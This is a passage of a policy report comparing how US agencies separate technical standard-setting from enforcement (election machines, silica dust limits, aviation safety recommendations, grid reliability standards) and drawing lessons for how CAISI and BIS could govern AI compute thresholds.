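|---|---|---|
| December 2010 to January 2015 | About four years | The update drafted in 2009 waited until March 2015 |
| March 2018 to February 2019 | About 11 months | The commission could not act on the committee's outline for version 2.0 |
| Since 9 July 2026 | Continuing in autumn 2026 | The commission cannot adopt any change to version 2.0 |

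New commissioners took office in January 2015 and adopted the update, version 1.1, within three months. This is good evidence that the empty seats, rather than the technical work, had delayed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) notes that the earlier gaps also delayed laboratory accreditation.

The NIST-led committee approved an outline of version 2.0 in September 2017, but six months later the commission lost its quorum again. The commission released the outline for public comment when the quorum returned in February 2019, and adopted the full guidelines in February 2021. Version 2.0 was the first complete rewrite of the guidelines. Stella calls it the first update since 2005, but that leaves out version 1.1.

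The missing quorums explain only part of the wait. Between December 2005 and February 2021, the commission lacked the three members it needed for a quorum for about five of the fifteen years. It had a quorum throughout the period after it adopted version 2.0, yet it took more than four years to certify the first machine to that version, in July 2025. The commissioners first had to accredit laboratories for the new version, and manufacturers had to design machines to it and get them through testing. The VotingWorks certification alone took nearly two years. Even with a quorum, such a system moves slowly, perhaps too slowly for frontier AI models, which may be out of date before the process ends.

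### What stops when the commissioners leave

In July 2026, the EAC lost its quorum for the third time. One commissioner had resigned on 30 April. On 9 July the president removed the two Democrats and allowed the remaining Republican to resign. The White House cited *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June Supreme Court decision that gave the president more power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

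White House officials had been frustrated by how slowly the commission updated its guidelines and had considered using emergency powers to get around it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump officials sought ways to sidestep election agency before firings, sources say*. In a March 2025 executive order, the president had directed the commission to begin revising the guidelines. But when he removed the commissioners, he left nobody who could adopt a revision.

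Its staff can still do a good deal. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026) published a list in August of what may and may not continue:

| Staff may | Staff may not |
|---|---|
| Test and certify machines under the existing programme manual | Adopt or change the guidelines |
| Run the existing laboratory programme | Accredit a new laboratory or revoke an existing accreditation |
| Pay out and oversee security grants | Change the programme manuals |
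| Draft policies for future commissioners to consider | Hold public hearings that feed into policy |

Certification continues because earlier commissioners planned for their own absence. They delegated the work to staff in policies adopted by at least three votes, most recently in 2024. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certification* (2026) records that on 29 April, the day before the first of the four left, the commissioners gave the executive director and general counsel new four-year terms and updated the succession plan. The VotingWorks approval in September relied on this delegation.

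The gap in the laboratory programme is worrying because staff could not revoke a careless laboratory's accreditation or accredit a replacement for one that closed. They also have to apply version 2.0 as it stands, even if somebody discovers an unforeseen kind of attack. Barbara Simons, a member of the commission's board of advisors, told Stella that the agency was "frozen in time".

The freeze also gives some protection. Trump's 2025 order sought to withdraw the certification of every EAC-certified machine and make manufacturers apply again under new criteria. Democracy Docket's *Federal voting commission says it can’t change rules after Trump sacked leadership* reports that staff can still decertify machines, but only under the existing standards and through a detailed procedure. The president could stop the commission's policy work by himself, but he needs new commissioners confirmed by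 the Senate to redirect it. CAISI, by contrast, has a single director whom the commerce secretary appoints, so a replacement can change its course on the first day.

### Money, updates and paralysis compared

| | Defence contractors | Voting machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives NIST's work its force | The Pentagon, through contracts | The EAC by certification, and states that require it |
| Who pays for outside testing | The contractor; the government for Level 3 | The manufacturer |
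| Who can change the binding version | The Pentagon, by amending its rules or contracts | At least three EAC commissioners |
| What happens when the enforcing side stops | Self-assessment and the threat of a fraud case remain | Certification continues under the old guidelines |

In both fields the tested company usually pays the tester, so testers have the same reason to please their clients as the FRONTIER Act's inspectors would. The voting system limits this problem fairly well because EAC staff are involved throughout and make the final decision. In the Pentagon's programme, the outside firm that a contractor hires to assess it also issues the Level 2 certificate. A government that used paid testers for AI would do better to copy the voting arrangement, though it would need more expert staff than the EAC because language models have a much wider range of uses than voting machines.

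NIST gets no share of the fees. Its money for voting work comes through the EAC, which passed $1.5 million of its $23.86 million budget to NIST in fiscal 2026. When House members tried to eliminate the EAC's funding, they also threatened the technical work behind the guidelines. Funding CAISI separately from the enforcing agency would avoid this dependence.

NIST cannot update the binding text in either case. It could publish Revision 3, and its committee could keep drafting voting guidelines while the EAC had no commissioners, but neither document could bind anyone until the enforcing agency acted. NIST also has no way to make an agency act. The EAC must explain a decision to accredit a laboratory outside NIST's list, but that requirement does not apply when there are no commissioners to make a decision or when an agency takes no action on a new version.

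Congress could address this by deciding in advance what happens when the enforcing agency does not act. For a compute threshold, it could let a revision proposed by CAISI take effect after, say, 180 days unless BIS rejected it with published reasons. A vacancy at BIS would then no longer prevent the threshold from being updated. But this would also give much more power to whoever controls CAISI. A safer version would let staff make small changes within limits set by Congress and leave larger changes to officials accountable for them. The EAC's staff can already certify machines under an existing manual in much the same way.

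## Bodies that recommend and agencies that regulate: workplace hazards and aviation safety

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies what injures workers or makes them ill, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Neither can make binding rules, but both send recommendations to agencies that can. The transportation secretary has to answer the Safety Board in writing within 90 days. The labor secretary only has to give "due regard" to advice from NIOSH's side, and no agency has to give even that to CAISI's findings.

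NIOSH recommended a limit on silica dust in 1974, and the government adopted it for most workplaces in 2016. Most of the delay had causes other than the separation of researchers from regulators, so it isn't strong evidence against separating them.

### How Congress divided workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created NIOSH and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and put them in different departments. OSHA, in the Labor Department, writes safety standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. NIOSH is in what is now the Department of Health and Human Services. Under *Title 29* of the U.S. Code, NIOSH's director can research any workplace hazard without waiting for a request, and must immediately forward a recommended standard to the labor and health secretaries. The health secretary appoints the director to a six-year term but can end it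 early.

NIOSH has more power to collect information than CAISI does. Its researchers can enter workplaces, and employers must show their safety records to either department. NIOSH's judgement also binds employers directly in one narrow area, because OSHA's rules require them to use NIOSH-approved respirators.

Otherwise, NIOSH's influence depends on OSHA. The *OSH Act of 1970* requires the labor secretary to consider the health secretary's recommendations when deciding which standards to write first, but not to reply to them. Yet the labor secretary must publish an explanation if a new rule differs substantially from a national consensus standard, which a private body such as the National Fire Protection Association writes. OSHA therefore has to justify departing from a private group's standard, but not from NIOSH's recommendations.

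### Silica dust from 1974 to 2016

Silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Cutting or grinding these materials releases dust fine enough to reach deep into the lungs, where it can cause cancer and silicosis, an incurable scarring disease. OSHA estimates that more than 2.3 million American workers may be breathing this dust, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*.

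In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, acknowledging that the labor secretary would also weigh other factors, such as feasibility. OSHA reacted quickly, announcing on 27 December 1974 that it was considering a rule. But according to a trade-association memo from February 1977, an OSHA contractor was still preparing studies of the inflationary impact. OSHA did not publish a proposal based on NIOSH's figure for another 36 years.

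OSHA reconsidered silica in 1988, as part of a much larger update, and proposed a limit of 100 micrograms for quartz, the most common form. This was twice the limit NIOSH recommended and not significantly different from the existing one. The choice reflected a scientific dispute. NIOSH had relied partly on a study that found declining lung function among Vermont granite workers, but a later study of the same group found that it had improved. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association that publishes its own exposure limits, found NIOSH's reasoning unpersuasive, according to OSHA's discussion of the evidence in NIOSH's archive.

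| Period | What happened to the silica limit | Who was responsible for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | NIOSH recommends 50 micrograms; OSHA announces that it may write a rule | OSHA |
| 1975 to 1987 | Economic studies, but no proposal | OSHA |
| 1988 to 1992 | OSHA roughly keeps the old limit in a general update, which a court then strikes down | OSHA, then the court |
| 1997 to 2011 | OSHA prepares a new proposal | OSHA |
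| 2011 to August 2013 | The White House budget office reviews the proposal | The White House |
| August 2013 to March 2016 | OSHA takes comments, holds hearings and issues the rule | OSHA |
| 2016 to December 2017 | Industry groups sue; the court upholds the rule | The court |

The budget office kept the draft for more than two years, according to a *rulemaking history and timeline* for the construction industry. The executive order on such reviews normally allows 90 days.

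OSHA's final limit was 50 micrograms, averaged over an eight-hour shift. Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica* notes that this matched NIOSH's 1974 recommendation and was OSHA's first update for silica since 1971. OSHA expected the rule to save more than 600 lives a year once it was fully effective. By that estimate, two years of White House review eventually led to more than 1,200 additional deaths, although silica diseases develop so slowly that nobody could identify the victims.

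NIOSH finished its recommendation in 1974, and OSHA took it up the same year. A duty to respond within 90 days would have made little difference then, because OSHA was already responding. The duty might have helped later if it had also required OSHA to publish a timetable and explain each missed date. OSHA would then have had to say publicly, sometime in the late 1970s, whether it had given up on the limit.

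### The court decision on 428 substances

OSHA knew it was falling behind. In its first two years it adopted about 425 exposure limits under a provision that let it copy existing standards without public comment. By 1988 it had completed only 24 standards for particular substances through the normal procedure. At that rate, writing limits for 428 substances would have taken about 300 years.

OSHA therefore tried to cover all 428 substances in a single rule. It began work in October 1987, published the proposal in June 1988, held a 13-day hearing and issued the rule in January 1989. The rule, OSHA's largest, tightened the limits for 212 substances and set limits for 164 that had none. OSHA chose substances for which ACGIH, a private association, recommended a new or stricter limit, although the government had a research institute whose job was to recommend such limits.

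Industry groups argued that OSHA had too little evidence for its limits, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, said they didn't protect workers enough. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, published by Justia, the judges allowed OSHA to cover many substances in one rule but held that each limit "must be able to stand independently", with its own evidence and explanation.

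Under a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk" at the existing exposure level, which requires at least an estimate of the risk's size. It must then show that the new limit reduces the risk as far as is feasible. Other courts have required OSHA to show feasibility industry by industry, so a limit for one chemical can require separate studies of foundries, shipyards and building sites.

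A NIOSH recommendation supplies only part of the evidence OSHA needs. NIOSH researchers can estimate the level at which a dust damages lungs, but OSHA still has to determine whether a small foundry can afford the ventilation. Even if OSHA had copied NIOSH's figures instead of ACGIH's, the rule would probably have failed without the rest of the evidence. CAISI's evaluations leave a similar gap. They measure what a model can do, while the test under the provision Lutnick used against Anthropic is whether there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. BIS would still have to connect the two, but it can do so with much less evidence than OSHA needs because the export-control statute exempts its decisions from most judicial review.

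### How much of the delay came from the division

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) measured how long OSHA took to complete each of the 58 significant standards it issued between 1981 and 2010. The average was 93 months, or seven years and nine months, from the first public sign that OSHA was working on a standard to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. On average, about 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal.

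GAO's interviewees mostly blamed the slow pace of OSHA's standard-setting on changing priorities, strict court review, and procedures that Congress and presidents had added since 1980. But OSHA officials thought that working with NIOSH on risk assessments could save "several months" per standard, which would be about 6 percent of the average time if it means six months. The two agencies had sometimes duplicated work, as when both assessed the risks of hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that causes cancer.

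Deadlines seem to matter much more. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The average for the other 49 follows from GAO's figures:

(58 × 93 − 9 × 55) ÷ 49 ≈ 100 months

The standards with outside deadlines therefore took a little over half as long as the rest. The deadlines account for only part of this difference, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from normal procedures and probably tended to intervene when a standard was popular or nearly ready. For example, OSHA had already started revising its rule on needle injuries when Congress gave it six months to finish.

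The general deadlines in the 1970 Act have evidently had much less effect than specific orders from Congress or a judge watching a single rule. The labor secretary is supposed to issue a standard, or decide not to, within 60 days after the comment period or hearing ends, but OSHA took an average of 39 months from proposal to final rule.

If waiting for another department's scientists were a major cause of delay, GAO's figures should show health standards taking longer than safety standards, because NIOSH's research on toxic substances matters most for health standards. But health standards took six years and four months on average, compared with eight and a half years for safety standards on things like ladders and machinery. Health standards were more likely to have outside deadlines, which explains part of the gap. Still, the slowest standard was a safety standard for scaffolds, which took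 19 years. Revae Moran, who led the study, said in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that this "doesn't necessarily make sense", and that OSHA had no record of the reasons.

Comparisons with other agencies are less clear. OSHA took about 50 percent longer to adopt rules than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). EPA may be faster because it combines the roles, with its own research laboratories, or because for many air pollutants it has deadlines, a list of substances from Congress and no duty to prove that each one is dangerous. The Transportation Department is faster still, although it gets many of its safety recommendations from an independent body.

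Politics affected both what OSHA worked on and whether its rules survived. The agency's heads typically stayed about three years, and new ones tended to change its priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, on a rule about repetitive strain and other ergonomic injuries, and work on other standards slowed. Congress then cancelled the ergonomics rule. Experts told GAO that lost court cases had also made OSHA try to write rules that no judge could overturn. OSHA officials denied this because, as Moran put it in EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, "they know they're going to be sued, no matter what".

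Mine safety helps separate these causes. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) is also in the Labor Department and gets recommendations from NIOSH. But its rules face the more lenient court test that applies to most federal agencies, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. The 1977 mine safety law also requires the labor secretary to respond within 60 days of receiving a NIOSH recommendation with supporting criteria, by proposing it as a rule, sending it to an advisory committee, or publishing reasons for doing neither.

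Despite these advantages, MSHA did not adopt the 50-microgram silica limit until April 2024, eight years after OSHA. NIOSH's original recommendation came before the 1977 law, so it did not trigger the 60-day deadline, but NIOSH recommended the same limit for coal mines in 1995. This single case suggests, but can't prove, that OSHA's heavy burden of proof does not fully explain the silica delay, and that a regulator can answer a recommendation promptly and still take decades to act on it.

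The division may have done more harm through NIOSH recommendations that OSHA never took up. GAO could not count these because its sample contains only standards that OSHA finished. OSHA might have found it harder to ignore scientists of its own. For recommendations that OSHA did take up, the separation from NIOSH probably caused months of delay rather than years.

### The 2025 cuts to NIOSH

On 1 April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, about 900 people by most counts, as part of a wider reorganisation under Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The cuts stopped much of the institute's work, including approving new respirators and screening coal miners for lung disease. The department brought back several hundred people that spring, and a federal judge in West Virginia ordered it to restore the miners' screening programme. In January 2026 the department withdrew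 the remaining layoff notices, but some employees had already left.

The labor secretary had no control over this decision, but within days the Labor Department's MSHA announced that it would postpone enforcing the new silica limit in coal mines, and gave the "restructuring" of NIOSH as one reason. An enforcing agency that depends on another department for equipment approvals or tests can lose them through a budget decision it had no part in.

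CAISI and BIS are under the same cabinet secretary, who would at least see how such a cut affected both agencies but can also put pressure on both. NIOSH was out of the labor secretary's reach because it is in another department, and its legal standing kept it formally in existence while most of its staff were under layoff notice, but neither protected its staff from the health secretary.

### The Safety Board's independence and the 90-day answer

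Congress created the Safety Board along with the Department of Transportation in 1966. At first the Board was attached to the department, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes aviation rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so an investigation could easily end with the Board blaming another part of its own department. In a law signed on 3 January 1975, Congress moved the Board out of the department and declared that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

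The Board is independent of the Transportation Department but not of the president. President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But a new transportation secretary cannot replace the Board's members or stop it from publishing a report, whereas the Commerce Department and White House were able to do this at CAISI.

The same 1975 law required the secretary to respond to the Board's safety recommendations. Under its current version, in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the secretary must reply formally within 90 days of receiving a recommendation, stating whether the department will begin procedures to adopt all of it, adopt part of it, or refuse it. The reply must include a proposed timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board then puts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database.

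The secretary must also report to Congress every year on recommendations about airlines. The report lists what the department has promised but not finished, explains any deadline it has missed, and repeats the reasons for each refusal from the previous year.

Only the secretary has this legal duty. The Board also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and states, and in NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* it asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The Board states on the same page that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." It keeps a recommendation open until it has enough information to decide whether the recipient's action is good enough. An agency therefore can't close a recommendation by declaring its own answer satisfactory, though the Board's decision has no legal force.

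The Board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body with no power to compel anyone, but the definition flatters it. The rate generally covers recommendations the Board has closed, and counts the share where it found the action acceptable. Suppose the Board made 100 recommendations and closed 60 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, with 25 still open. The acceptance rate would be:

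60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 80 percent

Yet recipients would have carried out only 60 of the 100. A recommendation can stay open for 15 years without lowering the rate. The rate also includes changes that companies would have made anyway after a crash, and it covers all recipients, so it is a poor measure of how often the FAA follows the Board's recommendations.

### Two recommendations and one collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was on Route 4, which follows the Potomac River and passes under the approach to one of the airport's runways. Investigators calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height could be as little as 75 feet below a landing plane. They also found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the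 airport more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

On 11 March, before finishing its investigation, the Board issued an urgent recommendation that the FAA permanently ban helicopters from that part of Route 4 whenever planes were using the runway concerned, and asked for an alternative route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the advice the same day. Three days later the FAA announced that it was permanently closing the section, which went further than the Board had asked.

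The 90-day duty had little to do with this speed. The crash had happened close to Congress, the FAA had already restricted the route temporarily, and it could make the closure permanent without writing a regulation or making anyone buy equipment. The FAA had the data on close encounters before the accident, but the Board analysed it and published a specific conclusion that the secretary would have found very hard to reject.

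The FAA has been much slower to act on a technology that might have warned the pilots. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position using a system called ADS-B Out. Equipment called ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can show pilots the aircraft around them, but the airliner had no such display. The Board had urged the FAA since 2008 to require ADS-B In, and the FAA still had not done so when the collision happened 17 years later.

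This is a harder decision than closing a few miles of a helicopter route. The FAA would have to write a rule, weigh its costs against its benefits, and make airlines and aircraft owners pay for equipment. The Board doesn't have to weigh costs when it recommends something, so it can say plainly what would have prevented an accident.

Sometimes the regulator has a good reason to refuse. The Board argued for years that children under two should have their own safety seats on planes instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA declined to require this in 2005 because it calculated that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, and that more people would die on the roads than the seats would save in the air. The Board disagreed, but the public could read the FAA's reasoning and check its assumptions.

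### What a duty to respond can force

A duty to respond makes a recommendation harder to ignore, because a named official has to choose an answer by a certain date. Journalists, legislators and victims' families can quote that answer if the same kind of accident happens again, so the official has a personal reason to take the recommendation seriously. Without the duty, an official can leave a report unread, and nobody can tell whether the government rejected it or forgot about it.

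| Technical body and regulator | Time to answer | What the regulator must provide | Deadline for acting on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIOSH to OSHA | None | "Due regard" when setting priorities | None |
| NIOSH to MSHA | 60 days | A proposed rule, referral to a committee, or published reasons | None for a final rule |
| Safety Board to the transportation secretary | 90 days | Acceptance with a timetable, or reasons for refusing | The secretary's own timetable, with no penalty for missing it |

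The duty cannot force the official to act. A secretary can accept a recommendation, publish a timetable and then miss every date in it. Congress has responded several times by requiring the Transportation Department to explain more, without requiring it to adopt any recommendation. In 2002 Congress ordered the department's pipeline officials to "fully comply" with the duty, which suggests that they had not been doing so. In 2003 it demanded regular reports on unfinished recommendations about large passenger vans, railway crossings and truck drivers' medical certificates. In 2010 it added the annual airline report, with explanations for missed deadlines.

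That restraint is deliberate and mostly sensible. If the Board's recommendations were binding, it would be a regulator that had to study costs, take public comments and defend its conclusions in court, and it would probably become as slow as OSHA.

Congress can still order a particular change when a regulator stalls for too long, and the public record of recommendations and the regulator's responses makes it easier to see where that is necessary. GAO's figures suggest that such orders work, since OSHA finished standards with deadlines set from outside the agency in little more than half the usual time.

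A duty for BIS to answer CAISI would need a much shorter deadline. Ninety days is reasonable for an aircraft part, but an AI model may have a successor by then. The order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days. The law could give BIS a few days to answer findings that CAISI marks as urgent and a month to answer the rest, although CAISI would then have to use the urgent label sparingly. To answer quickly, BIS could impose a temporary restriction or explain why it had decided against one.

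Publication would be harder to arrange for CAISI than for the Safety Board, which investigates accidents that have usually been on the news and can publish nearly everything it finds. CAISI might be warning BIS about a flaw that hackers could use the same day if the warning were public. Keeping the recommendation and the answer secret would remove public pressure, so the law would need a substitute, such as sending both documents to the relevant committees of Congress at once and publishing them when the developer has fixed the flaw. CAISI would also need the legal right to issue a recommendation without the commerce secretary's approval. Otherwise the secretary could block an awkward recommendation to avoid having to answer it.

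## Electric grid reliability: an expert body writes standards and a regulator approves them

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit organisation, writes technical standards for the American power grid. The standards bind power companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, approves them. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the text itself. NERC has a stronger position than NIOSH or the Safety Board because FERC has to get any reliability standard it wants from NERC.

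NERC also audits companies and fines them, under FERC's supervision. The grid is therefore only partly an example of separating expertise from enforcement.

### From peer pressure to section 215

NERC's predecessor was founded in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the Northeast. Its standards were voluntary, and it relied on peer pressure to get utilities to follow them. Utilities had a reason to care about each other's conduct, because on a connected grid one company's mistake can cut off power to its neighbours' customers. In the late 1990s an industry panel and a government task force both recommended mandatory standards, and NERC helped draft a bill, but Congress did not pass it.

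In August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to it. In 2005 Congress enacted NERC's draft legislation almost word for word as section 215 of the Federal Power Act, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). First and Faugust are FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, and they tend to present disputes from FERC's side.

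### How a standard becomes binding

A drafting team of mostly industry specialists writes a standard and posts it for public comment. Companies and other interested groups then vote, and the draft normally needs two-thirds approval. If it passes, NERC's board adopts it and files it with FERC.

FERC may approve a standard that it finds reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. Section 215 requires it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. FERC does not think this requires it to presume NERC is right. NERC has to explain its technical reasoning, and FERC has said it cannot give weight to expertise without an explanation.

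If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back. By spring 2025 it had done this with only three standards, three interpretations and one definition, according to First and Faugust. Much more often, it approves a standard and separately orders NERC to improve it. FERC can do this because section 215 lets it order a new or modified standard on "a specific matter". One critic argued that this amounted to conditional approval, which the law does not mention. FERC replied that it was using two separate powers. The advantage is that an imperfect standard binds companies while NERC works on a better one.

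FERC used this method heavily from the start. It approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards but ordered changes to 56 of those 83, and it held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. By March 2016 it had issued 819 directives about standards.

The industry vote could still block a change that FERC had ordered. In 2010 FERC complained that this had delayed one project indefinitely and told NERC to amend its rules. NERC and trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC had to submit something but could propose an equally effective alternative. Under the resulting Rule 321, NERC's board can return a draft for more work, hold a conference and a new vote that needs only 60 percent approval, or have a compliant draft prepared without another vote.

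### Audits, fines and appeals

NERC delegates most enforcement to regional organisations, which audit companies and handle violations that companies report themselves. When NERC imposes a fine, it files a notice and the record of the case with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and the fine can take effect on the 31st day. Asking for a review does not suspend the fine unless FERC says so. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the fine. It can also fine a company on its own initiative.

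The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations. This is the 2025 figure, because the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increases. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a lapse in government funding had left the office without the necessary price data.

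Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million, one of the larger penalties, after a blackout in February 2008. An engineer had switched off a second layer of protection without telling the dispatcher in the control centre. The limit at the time was $1 million per violation per day, so the penalty equalled the maximum for a single violation lasting 25 days.

Most cases are much smaller and end in a settlement. First and Faugust count 1,025 violations in NERC's spreadsheet filings from 2011 to 2020, and only 44 of them had no settlement agreement. FERC has re-examined the whole record of a contested penalty only once, and it upheld the $52,000 fine.

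At first, NERC and the regional organisations prepared a full file for every violation, however minor. Companies reported over 1,200 violations in 2008, and a backlog built up. In October 2009 NERC put 564 proposed penalties against 140 companies into a single filing, and it later moved to a system that concentrates on the most serious risks. An agency that checked thousands of cloud customers would probably have to concentrate on the most serious risks too, and could save a few years by doing so from the start.

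### Cold weather before and after the Texas storm

After a cold spell disrupted the Southwest's grid in 2011, NERC began work on a cold-weather standard. It ended the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather a low priority in 2013, and relied on guidelines and training instead. First and Faugust consider this one of NERC's most regrettable mistakes. Despite the guidelines, a third of the generator owners and operators in a later survey still had no provisions for winter as of 2019.

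In February 2021 equipment froze at power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, and gas-fired plants also ran short of fuel. With too little power available, grid operators cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. It was the largest controlled power cut in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). NERC could write standards for the power plants but not for gas wells, because section 215 covers only the power system.

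NERC had already restarted work on cold weather after another storm in 2018. It took four rounds of standards to reach the present rules:

| Standard | NERC filed it | FERC approved it | What FERC ordered next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 and two related standards | June 2021 | August 2021 | No changes |
| EOP-012-1 | October 2022 | February 2023 | Clearer exemptions and shorter deadlines, within 12 months |
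| EOP-012-2 | February 2024 | June 2024 | Five changes, including outside checks on exemptions, within nine months |
| EOP-012-3 | April 2025 | September 2025 | Reports every two years, but no changes |

The first round required plant owners to prepare plans for cold weather, inspect their equipment every year and train staff. The second required them to fix equipment that could not withstand a specified temperature. But owners could exempt themselves for technical, commercial or operational reasons, and existing plants had 60 months to add freeze protection. FERC approved the standard anyway, so that some requirements would be enforceable, and told NERC to tighten the exemptions and the deadline.

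The third revision of the exemptions failed in the industry vote. The first ballot won about 42 percent approval. The second, which NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025) dates to November and December 2024, won 44.54 percent. The draft needed 67 percent and would have failed even under Rule 321's easier test of 60 percent. On 10 January 2025 NERC's board ordered a new draft that would go to public comment but not another ballot. To explain the decision, NERC (2025) pointed to FERC's deadline of 27 March. NERC filed the standard two weeks after that date.

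FERC put EOP-012-3 into force on 1 October 2025, 13 days after approving it, so that it would apply that winter. Under NERC's timetable, it would have taken effect three months later. Plants were already bound by the previous version, EOP-012-2, but the government and industry took more than four and a half years after the storm to settle the rules.

Each owner calculates an extreme cold temperature for its plant from years of hourly weather records. Generating units that enter commercial operation in October 2027 or later must be able to run at that temperature from the start, unless they are exempt. Owners of existing units get up to 48 months to install new freeze protection and 24 months to repair the protection they already have. If a unit fails because of freezing, the owner must fix it before the following December, but can take up to three years to fix the same weakness in its other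 units.

Owners can no longer approve their own exemptions. The body that enforces the standard, usually one of the regional organisations, has to validate each one, and the owner must review it at least every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators supported the standard but objected to allowing exemptions where the cost of freeze protection would force an owner to close a plant early or lead it to cancel one still in development. They said reviewers would have to make subjective judgements about a plant's finances. NERC replied that reviewers could audit owners' claims even though the facts would differ from plant to plant.

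FERC kept both exemptions because it thought companies now needed a settled rule more than another small improvement. But it ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, on how many exemptions owners request and get, and on what grounds. This is a sensible compromise after four rounds, though FERC may not learn whether the exemptions are too generous until another cold winter.

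### Industry votes, delay and secrecy

The cold-weather ballots strongly support the criticism that industry has too much control over NERC's standards. The voters, who included the companies that would have to pay for freeze protection, twice rejected changes that the regulator ordered. Defenders of the vote can answer that plant engineers know what their equipment can withstand, and that a rule they helped write is more likely to work. NERC's board can also bypass the vote, as it did here.

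But the board did not use Rule 321 until 2024, when it was about to miss a FERC deadline for a standard on solar plants and similar equipment. A conference then produced a draft that passed. The rule depended on a FERC order until November 2023, when FERC approved a change that lets the board act without one in "extraordinary circumstances." The rule would not have helped in 2013, when NERC itself gave up on a cold-weather standard. FERC could have ordered one but apparently did not, so industry is not solely to blame.

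The record on speed is mixed. NERC estimated in 2007 that most standards would take 12 months to develop and complicated ones 15, but the average was 21.7 months. By 2010 it had addressed only about 15 percent of FERC's first large set of directives. Companies complained that FERC was issuing so many directives that their specialists had no time for their ordinary jobs. NERC eventually caught up, addressing 773 of FERC's 819 directives by March 2016.

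Even the slower figure is much shorter than OSHA's average of 93 months. The comparison favors NERC, because many of its projects were amendments and the 21.7 months leave out FERC's review. But FERC took only two to five months to review each round of the cold-weather standards, so the difference would still be large with that review included.

Secrecy is a narrower problem. FERC's rules require a notice of penalty to name the company and describe its violation, and FERC expects these notices to be public unless publication could endanger the grid's security. That exception matters most for cybersecurity violations. If NERC withholds a utility's name, the public cannot judge whether the fine was adequate or whether the same company keeps breaking the rules. The argument for withholding the name is that it would help attackers choose a target, which is convincing until the utility has fixed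 the weakness and much less so afterwards. FERC still supervises NERC in confidential cases because it sees them.

The results have been good for the problems that caused the 2003 blackout. One cause was trees touching power lines, and no tree contact has set off a chain of failures across the grid since then. The worst tree-related outage since, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust acknowledge that this record could be "sheer luck", and two major blackouts with other causes followed in 2008 and 2011.

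### What could carry over to compute thresholds

CAISI could draft a compute threshold and a method for counting operations, then submit both to BIS. BIS could approve the draft or return it with reasons, but could not substitute its own number. If BIS thought the draft ignored something important, such as models that need little compute to train but a lot to run, it could order CAISI to address that by a certain date. This would give CAISI a definite role in setting the threshold, which NIST did not have under Biden's order.

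FERC's practice of approving a standard and ordering improvements at the same time would be especially useful. BIS could quickly put a rough threshold into force while CAISI worked on the next version. The binding version would be less likely to go unrevised, as the Pentagon's did, because a revision would already be under way with a deadline.

Section 215 sets no deadline for FERC to decide on a standard, an omission that a law on AI should not copy. FERC has acted fairly promptly on cold weather standards, but an agency with less interest in the subject could leave a draft unanswered for years. BIS would need a deadline, much like the one the transportation secretary has for responding to the Safety Board.

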